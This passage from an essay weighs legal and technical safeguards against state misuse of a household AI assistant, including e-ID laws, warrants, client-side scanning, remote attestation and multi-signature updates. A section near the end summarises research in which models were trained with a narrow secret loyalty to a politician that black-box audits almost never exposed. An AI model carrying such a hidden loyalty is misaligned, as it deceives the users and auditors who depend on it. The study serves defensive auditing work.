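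But courts depend on evidence and usually act only after the misuse has happened. In the election example, a judge would need to know how many voters heard the false answer, and the operator's logs might be the only source. Courts can also be too slow, as India's were with Aadhaar. Elections are a weaker check on this kind of misuse than on most others, because the misuse may help decide who wins. In Xinjiang, neither courts nor elections protected residents.

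### Private concentration may be worse

If the government does not provide an assistant, most people will probably use one from a few large, unelected companies. Schneier expects both companies and governments to exploit what people say. Voters could at least hold a public service accountable, which is part of the case for public AI.

This is a good argument where the real alternative is one or two foreign suppliers beyond the reach of local courts. It is weaker where several companies compete, because residents who distrust one assistant can check its answers against another's. A company also cannot imprison its customers or stop their pensions, although a state can force it to hand over information it holds about them, as the FSB tried to do with Yandex.

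A state mandate can leave private companies' power in place. Russia's mandate would put a private company's assistant on every new phone, and South Korea's programme relies on three groups of companies. If such a service became impossible to refuse, the supplier would still influence the answers, and its users could not leave.

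## Legal and institutional safeguards

Laws and institutions can make a shared AI service harder to misuse, but somebody can usually repeal or ignore them. The main safeguards block different kinds of misuse, so a country that adopts only one may still be exposed to the others.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Who enforces it | Who could remove or ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to refuse without losing services | Penalising people who decline | Courts, if residents can sue | Parliament |
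| Maintained non-digital alternative | Practical compulsion, and cutting people off | Courts | Whoever sets the budget for counters and staff |
| Limits on purpose and data sharing | Function creep and political profiling | A data protection authority | Parliament or a ministry, by adding exceptions |
| Warrants for access | Searches of household conversations | Judges | Security services with their own connection |
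| Independent operator | A minister's private order to change answers | Courts, and a board the minister cannot dismiss | Parliament, or courts that allow dismissals |
| Several competing operators | The same slanted answer in every home | A competition authority, and users who switch | A ministry that licenses only one |
| Outside audit | Hidden changes by insiders or suppliers | The auditor, and anyone who acts on its report | An operator that withholds records |
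| Authority that expires | Temporary powers that become permanent | The legislature that must renew them | A legislature that renews them without scrutiny |

### Switzerland's electronic identity

The Swiss have argued about many of these safeguards while planning an electronic identity card, or e-ID. The e-ID lets people prove online who they are, or just that they are old enough to buy something. Like an AI assistant, it could become necessary for dealing with offices, banks and shops.

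Under Switzerland's first e-ID law (Bundesblatt, *E-ID-Gesetz*, 2019), the state would have confirmed each person's identity and supplied the data to "identity providers", which would have run the system. About 64% of voters rejected the law in March 2021. The Swiss government's *e-ID Act* says the main reason was that private companies would have issued the e-ID.

Parliament passed a new e-ID law by a large majority in December 2024, and opponents forced a referendum, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID* (2025). This time the state issues the e-ID and runs the system behind it. People get the e-ID for free and keep it on their own phones. SwissCommunity's *The people are to vote again* reports that Digitale Gesellschaft, which had played a big part in defeating the first law, saw "major improvements". On 28 September 2025 voters accepted the law with 50.39% in favour.

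Because the result was so close, the justice minister, Beat Jans, told officials to adopt the opponents' main criticisms as far as possible. The Swiss government's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026) describes the changes:

- The state's phone app, swiyu, will block requests for a person's social insurance number unless the organisation asking has a legal right to it.
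- Organisations must list in a public register what they intend to ask for and why. The app will warn users about an organisation that is not registered or asks for too much, and as a last resort the Federal Office of Justice can exclude offenders.

The losing side in the vote therefore still improved the system. Separately, each person will receive several technically different e-IDs and present each one only once, so that nobody can use technical traces to link two transactions. But for data other than the social insurance number, the app only warns people about excessive requests, and someone desperate for a flat may ignore the warning. Single-use e-IDs also can't stop a landlord and a bank from matching their records if both have asked for the same person's name and date of birth.

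The Swiss government had planned to launch the e-ID on 1 December 2026, but it was still not available early that month. Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026) had reported in June that it would not arrive that year. Applicants will have to record a short video of their face, and officials want to get better at detecting deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Switzerland seeks new e-ID chief as digital identity rollout remains delayed*. Officials expect the underlying infrastructure to work in the first half of 2027, but they have set no date for the e-ID itself.

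### The right to refuse, and somewhere else to go

Swiss law does not require anyone to have an e-ID, and the government said in its 2023 explanation of the bill that people could still identify themselves in person without one. This protects people who can reach a staffed counter, but it does not ensure that counters stay open. Ana also had a right to refuse the assistant panel, but that right did not help her once the pension office opened only two mornings a week.

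Campaigners launched an initiative on 17 November 2026 to put stronger guarantees in the Swiss constitution. Inside IT's *Volksinitiative will Freiwilligkeit der E-ID absichern* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, access to goods and services could not depend solely on an e-ID, and people without one could not be put at a disadvantage. The federal and cantonal governments could not use their digital wallets for payments or to monitor behaviour. The campaigners have until May 2028 to collect 100,000 signatures.

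According to Biometric Update's *Swiss campaign seeks constitutional safeguards as digital identity rollout advances*, organisations would have to offer an equivalent digital alternative to the e-ID. That would help someone who distrusts the state's app, but not someone without a smartphone.

Without a constitutional guarantee, making the e-ID compulsory would take only a change in the law. Amending the Swiss constitution requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The e-ID law won in only eight of the 26 cantons, so it would have failed under that rule. The campaign needs the same double majority, but if it succeeds, a later government will find the guarantee hard to remove.

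Switzerland also shows how a state can keep an alternative available without charging more for it. Since 2 November, citizens have been able to choose between an identity card with a chip, which stores a facial image and two fingerprints, and the older card without one. Both cost adults 65 francs, according to Biometric Update's *Switzerland to launch optional biometric ID cards on November 2*. But the card without a chip is mainly for use within Switzerland, so choosing it may make travel less convenient.

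### Binding duties in the EU and guidance from the UN

The European Union's guarantee is broader than the Swiss one and already binding. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, but people do not have to use it. Those who don't must not face restrictions or disadvantages in public and private services, the job market or running a business, and other existing ways of proving identity must remain available.

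National courts must apply this regulation even if it conflicts with national law, and no single government can repeal it. But a bank could probably comply by keeping its own login app, so the regulation does not guarantee service from a person at a counter. It also covers only the wallet, so a country that put an AI assistant in every home would need a separate rule to protect people who refused it.

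In September 2024 the United Nations published a safeguards framework for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. It advises governments to avoid excluding people, protect their autonomy and give them effective ways to seek redress. The framework covers more kinds of system than the EU regulation, but it is only guidance, so a pensioner who loses her income because she has no digital identity cannot sue under it. Its principles would help her more if her parliament wrote them into law, or if a lender made them a condition of funding a new system.

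### Limits on data and warrants for access

A purpose limit might let the assistant use a recording to answer a question about a pension but forbid the operator from searching it for political opinions. Exceptions can undo this limit, especially broad ones for security or "improving services". A narrower law would list the permitted uses, as the Dutch grid companies do for meter readings, and require a new vote to add another.

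Under a warrant requirement, the police must persuade a judge before they can see household records. The European Court of Human Rights examined a weakness of such requirements in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law required a judge's approval before the security services could intercept phone calls, but the services had a direct connection to the networks and did not have to show the approval to the phone company. The court considered this arrangement particularly open to abuse because nobody outside the services could stop an interception that no judge had approved.

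The FSB's demand for round-the-clock access to Yandex's smart-home data raises the same problem. A warrant requirement protects a household only if the operator sees the warrant before releasing any data and can refuse requests without one. The warrant should also name a person or a home, because a judge's approval to search a whole city's recordings for talk of a protest would protect almost nobody.

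### Who should run the service?

Swiss voters chose a state operator for the e-ID over private ones. The operator is not independent, because the Federal Office of Justice, which leads the programme, is part of the Federal Department of Justice and Police. Its lack of independence is less worrying because people keep their e-IDs on their own phones and the state should not be able to follow how they use them. A household assistant that sends conversations to central servers would give its operator far more information, so the operator's independence would matter more.

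Independence is also becoming harder to guarantee in the United States. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended a ninety-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Even if a federal agency that ran an assistant had an excellent charter, the president could therefore dismiss its director for following it. Congress could still require ministers and officials to put their instructions to the operator in writing and publish them, which would at least make it riskier to give orders privately.

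Having several competing operators would limit the damage any one of them could do. The Swiss government had planned to let people keep the e-ID in other companies' apps but dropped this to save money, which shows that a safeguard can disappear without anyone voting against it.

On 1 December 2026, Sweden opened applications for SverigeID, a state e-ID offered alongside BankID. BankID reports that 99.9% of registered citizens aged 18 to 67 use its service. Biometric Update's *Sweden launches state-issued SverigeID with police portal first* reports that SverigeID initially works only on the police authority's website and that each bank will decide whether to accept it. SverigeID will not give Swedes a real way to leave BankID until most services accept it.

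BMDS (2026), the German digital ministry's draft bill, notes that EU law allows a state to provide the wallet itself, commission someone else to provide it or recognise a private one. The bill would keep all three options open and let the responsible ministry choose. That is flexible, but Switzerland put much the same question to a public vote.

Competition also depends on portability, the right to move one's records to another operator. EU data protection law includes this right, but not where an organisation needs the data for a public task, so it might not cover a state-run assistant. A law that closed this gap should require the old operator to send the records directly to the new one, because if residents receive the only copy, a landlord can ask to see it.

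### What an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor can find problems that a ministry is reluctant to discuss. The Swiss Federal Audit Office examined the e-ID programme, which has an approved budget of about 182 million francs, and found several key tasks unfinished. Biometric Update's *Why Switzerland postponed the rollout of its digital ID* attributes an earlier delay to the auditors' findings, which included concerns about encryption.

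Auditing a project's progress is easier than detecting political misuse. In the earlier example of voice checks on 100,000 pensioners, suppose someone at the operator targets critics of the housing authority with twenty deliberate failures, hidden among the 2,000 accidental ones. An auditor who knows which 200 pensioners have criticised the authority would expect about four failures among them but find about 24.

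The auditor needs individual records and some knowledge of who might be a target. This creates a risk, because a vindictive official would want a list of critics. She could reduce the risk by taking the names from public meeting minutes and giving the operator only her conclusions.

Caputo proposes three legal changes for government AI. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency would have to go through a new legal process before making any update that amounted to amending the rule the system applies. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

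The second proposal would be especially useful for a household assistant if it also covered edits to the model's instructions. It would need an exception for urgent security repairs, with a review afterwards so that the operator could not call every change urgent. The third is riskier because an audit might show that the assistant calculates pensions accurately but miss that it treats critics differently, and a court that deferred to the audit could miss it too.

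### Notice, challenge and correction

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose judging government AI rules by whether an affected person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and see it corrected. They distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can enforce, because an agency may have a duty to tell people about its AI even though nobody can make it do so.

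One study is based on 49 documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. Its main finding concerns North Carolina, which supplied 31 of the documents. As of 8 September 2026, the state's agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems, but people affected by those systems had gained little that they could use.

| What a benefits claimant needs | What North Carolina's AI rules provide |
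| --- | --- |
| Notice | Agencies must tell people who may be affected, but the policy says it creates no enforceable right |
| A way to challenge the decision | A recommendation to set up a feedback mechanism by December 2026 |
| Correction | A recommendation to appoint staff who can pass problems on by December 2027, and to leave final decisions to a person |

Claimants can still use the ordinary appeals process, including county and state hearings and then the courts. But someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it. Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the gap partly to legal authority, since a governor can order agencies to make inventories, but only the legislature can create new rights to sue. One council member said that the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while the mandates are in the budget.

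They also warn that inventories and public plans could win people's trust before any protection exists, although they have not shown that this is happening. They had only one report from each of the other 18 states, so they could not tell whether those states have the same gap. They also did not interview residents. Their test is still a good one for a household assistant. Ana's father would fail at the first step if the pension office told him only that there had been a technical fault.

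A public notice can be useless if nobody sees it. Opponents of the Swiss e-ID asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the 2025 vote, partly because the state-controlled telecoms company Swisscom had given 30,000 francs to the yes campaign. cash.ch's *Die Abstimmung zur E-ID wird nicht wiederholt* reports that three of the five judges thought this complaint came too late. An official website had listed the donation on 26 August, but the opponents acted only after a newspaper reported it on 21 September. The other two judges said hardly anyone knew the website existed. According to SRF's *E-ID-Abstimmung muss nicht wiederholt*, they considered the donation unconstitutional but too small to overturn the result.

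A household assistant's operator could announce a change deep in a settings menu. The time limit for challenging a decision should therefore start when the person receives a notice she is likely to read, such as a letter.

### Authority that expires

An expiry clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the power, whereas without the clause opponents would have to win one to repeal it.

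American surveillance law shows both the value and the limits of expiry dates. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, Congress ended bulk collection as part of the 2015 renewal, and in March 2020 it let the section lapse. The deadlines gave critics regular chances to challenge the law, but those chances achieved little until the public knew what the government was doing.

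Legislators would find it harder to let a household service lapse than a surveillance power. If pensions and clinic bookings depended on the assistant, few would vote to switch it off, and renewal would become a formality. Expiry dates work better if each function, such as keeping recordings or sharing data with the police, has its own, so that a legislature can end one without stopping anyone's pension.

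### Can a government simply remove its own limits?

A government that can put an assistant in every home may also be able to repeal the rules that restrain it. This objection is serious, and there are many examples of safeguards that did not last. The Dutch right to keep an old electricity meter lasted about fifteen years. Russia lost its case in Strasbourg in 2015 and stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

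Some limits are much easier to remove than others. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a 2024 US federal memorandum that required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. A new memorandum removed both protections in April 2025, but the duty to keep inventories remained. They conclude that rights in legislation take longer to create but last longer. Legislatures can still delay these rights, as the EU did when it postponed duties for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

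Putting a limit in a constitution or an international treaty makes repeal slower and more public. Giving several bodies a veto also helps. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for dividing power over AI among many institutions in this way, but it assumes a liberal democracy and treats authoritarian states as a separate question. A formal veto would have given little protection in Xinjiang, where the courts were not independent.

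Repeal is also politically harder if many people, including influential ones, use the alternatives. A minister will find it easier to close the last pension counters when they serve a few hundred people than when they serve a third of the city.

The most durable limit may be to avoid creating the records or powers at all. If the operator deletes recordings after a day, a new government that repeals the privacy law can search only what people say from then on, whereas it could immediately search five years of recordings if the operator had kept them. Deletion works only if the operator does it, which is hard to confirm without software that outsiders can verify.

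## Technical safeguards

Technical safeguards can prevent some kinds of misuse, or at least expose them, even after the people in charge stop following the rules. For a household assistant, the main options are a physical switch, data processing inside the home, open model weights, reproducible builds, remote attestation, and updates that require several signatures. Each protects only part of the system, which extends from a microphone in the home to a remote server.

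### Switches and processing inside the home

A physical switch breaks the circuit that powers the panel or its microphone. Software cannot close the circuit again, so neither an intruder nor a bad update could make the panel listen to Ana's family while the switch was off. A mute button that only signals the software to stop listening can look identical without giving this protection. An inspector would have to open a few panels to check the wiring and look for a second microphone.

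But people have to turn the panel on to use it. Ana's father needs the microphone for his monthly pension check, and a family that talks to the assistant while cooking will probably leave it on all day. The operator may also be able to see which panels are off. In Xinjiang the authorities treated avoiding the front door as suspicious, and a government could treat a switched-off panel the same way.

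With processing inside the home, the model runs on a chip in the panel or phone, so an ordinary question never has to leave the building. An intruder who wants a million families' conversations must then break into a million devices instead of one data centre. However, a cheap panel can run only a fairly small model, and booking a clinic visit still requires contacting the clinic. Most importantly, someone outside the household writes the software that controls what the device sends out.

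### When the state chooses what the software looks for

The clearest example is client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks messages or pictures before the phone encrypts them. To find known images of child abuse, the software turns each picture into a short code, called a perceptual hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. It compares this code with a list of codes for known images and reports any match, doing nearly all the processing on the phone.

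Whoever supplies the list therefore decides what the phone reports. The codes do not show which pictures they came from, so the phone's owner cannot tell whether a list of abuse images also contains a protest poster. Green Dam had a similar flaw, since it censored political text even though it ran on people's own computers.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue that client-side scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, though they accept that little or nothing leaves a device when the software finds no match. They call its help to the police "at best problematic", because it can fail, offenders can evade it and governments can abuse it. They also deny that running the scanner on the device makes it safer. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), their view is that client-side scanning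 amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images online, replies that matching known images is effective, already in use and protects privacy. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, the charity's technology chief has dismissed the technical objections as "misconceptions", and its head of policy said that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. The last point is strong, because a judge can't order detection against an abuser whom nobody suspects yet.

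Supporters can also propose controls on the list. In 2021 Apple planned to scan photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, using only codes that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied. One government could not easily have added a poster to such a list. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, and a company can keep such a rule only while the law allows it. The critics' argument about abuse therefore seems right wherever the state writes the list, even if matching works as well as the charity claims.

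Scientists also dispute that it works that well. In an open letter of 1 December 2026, about 600 of them said that common matching methods are less accurate and secure than their makers claim, and that nobody can detect new images or grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them) with error rates below a few per cent. If software in a million homes checked five innocent pictures a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would send 50,000 false reports daily. According to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, the scientists also warned that governments could use the same scanner to find memes that criticise them. They compared it to a camera in every living room that watches for domestic disputes, which is worryingly similar to a wall panel.

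In early December 2026, it was unclear whether EU law would allow client-side scanning. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed it in 2022, but the European Parliament and later the member states rejected it. A temporary law from July 2026 lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. The law excludes end-to-end encrypted services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. It also rules out client-side scanning, which the previous temporary law had permitted, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

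Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law too. On 1 December, a leak showed that the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to drop the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could bring back client-side scanning. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. At least nine governments want to let companies look for new images and grooming as well. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

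"Voluntary" here means that the company chooses to scan messages. The people whose messages it scans have not agreed to the scanning, much as residents don't choose the programs that a state requires phone makers to install.

### Open weights and reproducible builds

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. If the operator publishes them, a university can run its own copy and test it without the operator knowing what it asked. But nobody can tell by reading billions of numbers whether the model's answers favour one party. Publication also doesn't prove that the panel on Ana's wall uses the same weights, or show what instructions the operator has added.

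Reproducible builds solve a similar problem for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that a device runs. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. If an outsider compiles the source and her file matches the panel's latest update, she knows the update was built from the source she read, because even one extra line of code would make the files differ.

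Anyone using this method still has to read the source code and can miss a lot in a long program. The method also works poorly for AI models, because training costs too much for most outsiders to repeat, and small differences in hardware can change the result.

### What a phone checks before it sends data to Apple

Neither measure shows what a distant server is running. Remote attestation fills that gap with a cryptographic proof of the server's software. The best-documented example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a large model has to see the request unencrypted, so the phone needs a reason to trust the machine that decrypts it. It gets one in several steps:

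1. Apple's system offers the phone a small group of servers. It does not know who is asking, because a relay that another company runs hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. Each server presents a certificate for its hardware and a signed fingerprint of all the code it is running.
3. The phone checks that the fingerprint matches a release in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection.
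4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Otherwise it sends them nothing.
5. The server answers and deletes the request.

Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its engineers should have no easy way to look at requests, even during an outage. Because the system cannot tell users apart, someone who took over one server could not steer a particular person's requests to it.

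A household assistant could copy only part of this design. A pension check must identify Ana's father, so it cannot be anonymous. To remember the family's habits, the assistant would have to store that data in the home, because the servers keep none.

### What outsiders can inspect, and whom they must trust

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that outside researchers can check the log, download each release, run it on a Mac that simulates a server, and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple has put the source code of some parts online, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

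Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers cannot rebuild the whole system and must study much of it as compiled files, which is slower. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. Until then, outsiders may know that a new version exists but be unable to see what it does.

In *PCC* (2024), Trail of Bits, an American security company, called Apple's design excellent but said that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. The company also warned that hardware can leak data, as with a flaw it had found in some graphics chips, including Apple's, that let an attacker on the same machine read another user's AI output. The review was independent but covered only Apple's announcement, before Apple had released any code.

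Users have had to trust more companies since June 2026, when Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, with chips from Nvidia and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that at least two independent suppliers must vouch for any component that could leak user data if compromised, and that Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. The full protections were to be phased in over the summer, with a revised security guide later in the year. Users therefore depend on several chip makers, and on the relay company not working with an attacker inside Apple. They depend most on Apple, which alone approves the server software and also writes the phone software that checks it.

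People who distrust Apple can buy another phone. Under a state mandate, residents could not switch, and one operator might write the software for both the panel and the server. Somebody outside the government would therefore need to control the part of the panel that does the checking.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

A server could pass every check and still run a model with a secret loyalty to one person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect such a loyalty. They trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally, then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty from the models' responses, without examining their internal workings.

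| What the auditor knew | Responses that exposed the loyalty |
| --- | --- |
| That models can have hidden loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger it, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

An automated auditing program, which held longer conversations, did no better without the politician's name.

The 17% was five responses out of thirty, enough that an auditor who already suspected the right politician would probably have caught that model. But when the researchers mixed much more ordinary conversation into the training data, no technique exceeded about 3%, and none of one model's 150 responses revealed anything.

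Auditors of a state assistant could at least draw up a list of likely beneficiaries. Testing 50 politicians against 20 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A national audit office could probably run that many, though there would be far more than 20 triggers to try. Even if the auditors guessed correctly, they would have to compare the results with those for other politicians, because models that had not been trained to be loyal sometimes gave answers that looked loyal too.

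Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying samples of it were. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the three samples with the highest rating was, which might still be enough to start an investigation. This check requires the supplier to hand over all its data, and a more skilful attacker might use examples that look innocent, as in the research on subliminal learning that Putin cited.

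The experiment used small models and few responses per test, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate for a national assistant. It also did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger note that such methods have found hidden objectives in earlier research where direct questioning failed, which is another reason to give auditors the weights.

### Updates that need several signatures

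A panel could hold the public keys of five organisations and accept only updates that at least three of them had signed. The five might be the operator, the data protection authority, a university, a consumers' association and a foreign testing laboratory. Apple's system has no such rule, and the Russian draft would let Yandex update its assistant without asking the phone's owner.

Suppose each organisation has a one in ten chance of signing a harmful update, through pressure or carelessness, and a one in ten chance of failing to sign an urgent repair on time.

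| Signatures needed | Chance that a harmful update gets through | Chance of delaying an urgent repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator's alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five organisations is better than relying on the operator alone, both for blocking harmful updates and for letting security fixes through. Requiring all five would leave security holes open too often. But the calculation assumes that the organisations fail independently. If one decree can compel all the domestic organisations at once, four domestic signatories give little more protection than one. A single foreign signatory cannot block an update under a three-of-five rule, so at least three signatories would have to be outside the government's reach. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may well refuse this.

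The signatories must also examine what they sign, which reproducible builds would make easier. The rule has to cover the model's instructions and any list of things to search for. Otherwise, the operator could change what the assistant does without sending an update.

### An emergency decree

Suppose a government facing a general strike issues a secret decree. It requires the home AI's operator to send out an update that forwards any conversation about the strike to the interior ministry, and it makes revealing this a crime.

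| Measure | Effect on the update | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical microphone switch | Prevents forwarding of speech while it is off | The panel has nothing to record |
| Several signatures | Prevents it if enough signatories refuse | The panel rejects the update |
| Remote attestation with a public log | Prevents an unlogged change to the servers, and reveals a logged one | The panel sends nothing to a server whose software is not in the log |
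| Reproducible builds | Reveal it | Anyone who rebuilds the update finds either the forwarding code or a mismatch |
| Processing inside the home | Neither | The panel itself picks out the conversations and sends them |
| Open weights | Neither | The forwarding code is outside the model |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | Neither | The model's answers have not changed |

Processing inside the home might even help the ministry, because each panel would search its own family's conversations and the state would need fewer computers.

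How well attestation works depends on whether the operator changes the servers or the panel. If it changes only the servers, it has to log the new version before any panel will use it. The log entry would show that something had changed, but under a 90-day rule like Apple's, the strike could be over before anyone could read the code. If the operator changes the panel, the new software could skip the check, so the old software would have to look up every panel update in a public log before installing it.

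Researchers abroad could read the log and the code without fear of the decree, but an engineer inside the country who noticed a mismatch would risk prison by reporting it. A measure that only reveals the update therefore works less well where people are afraid to speak up.

If the signatories refused, the government could still publish the order and cut off every panel that had not installed the update. Ana could keep the old software, but her father would have to go back to the pension counter across the city.
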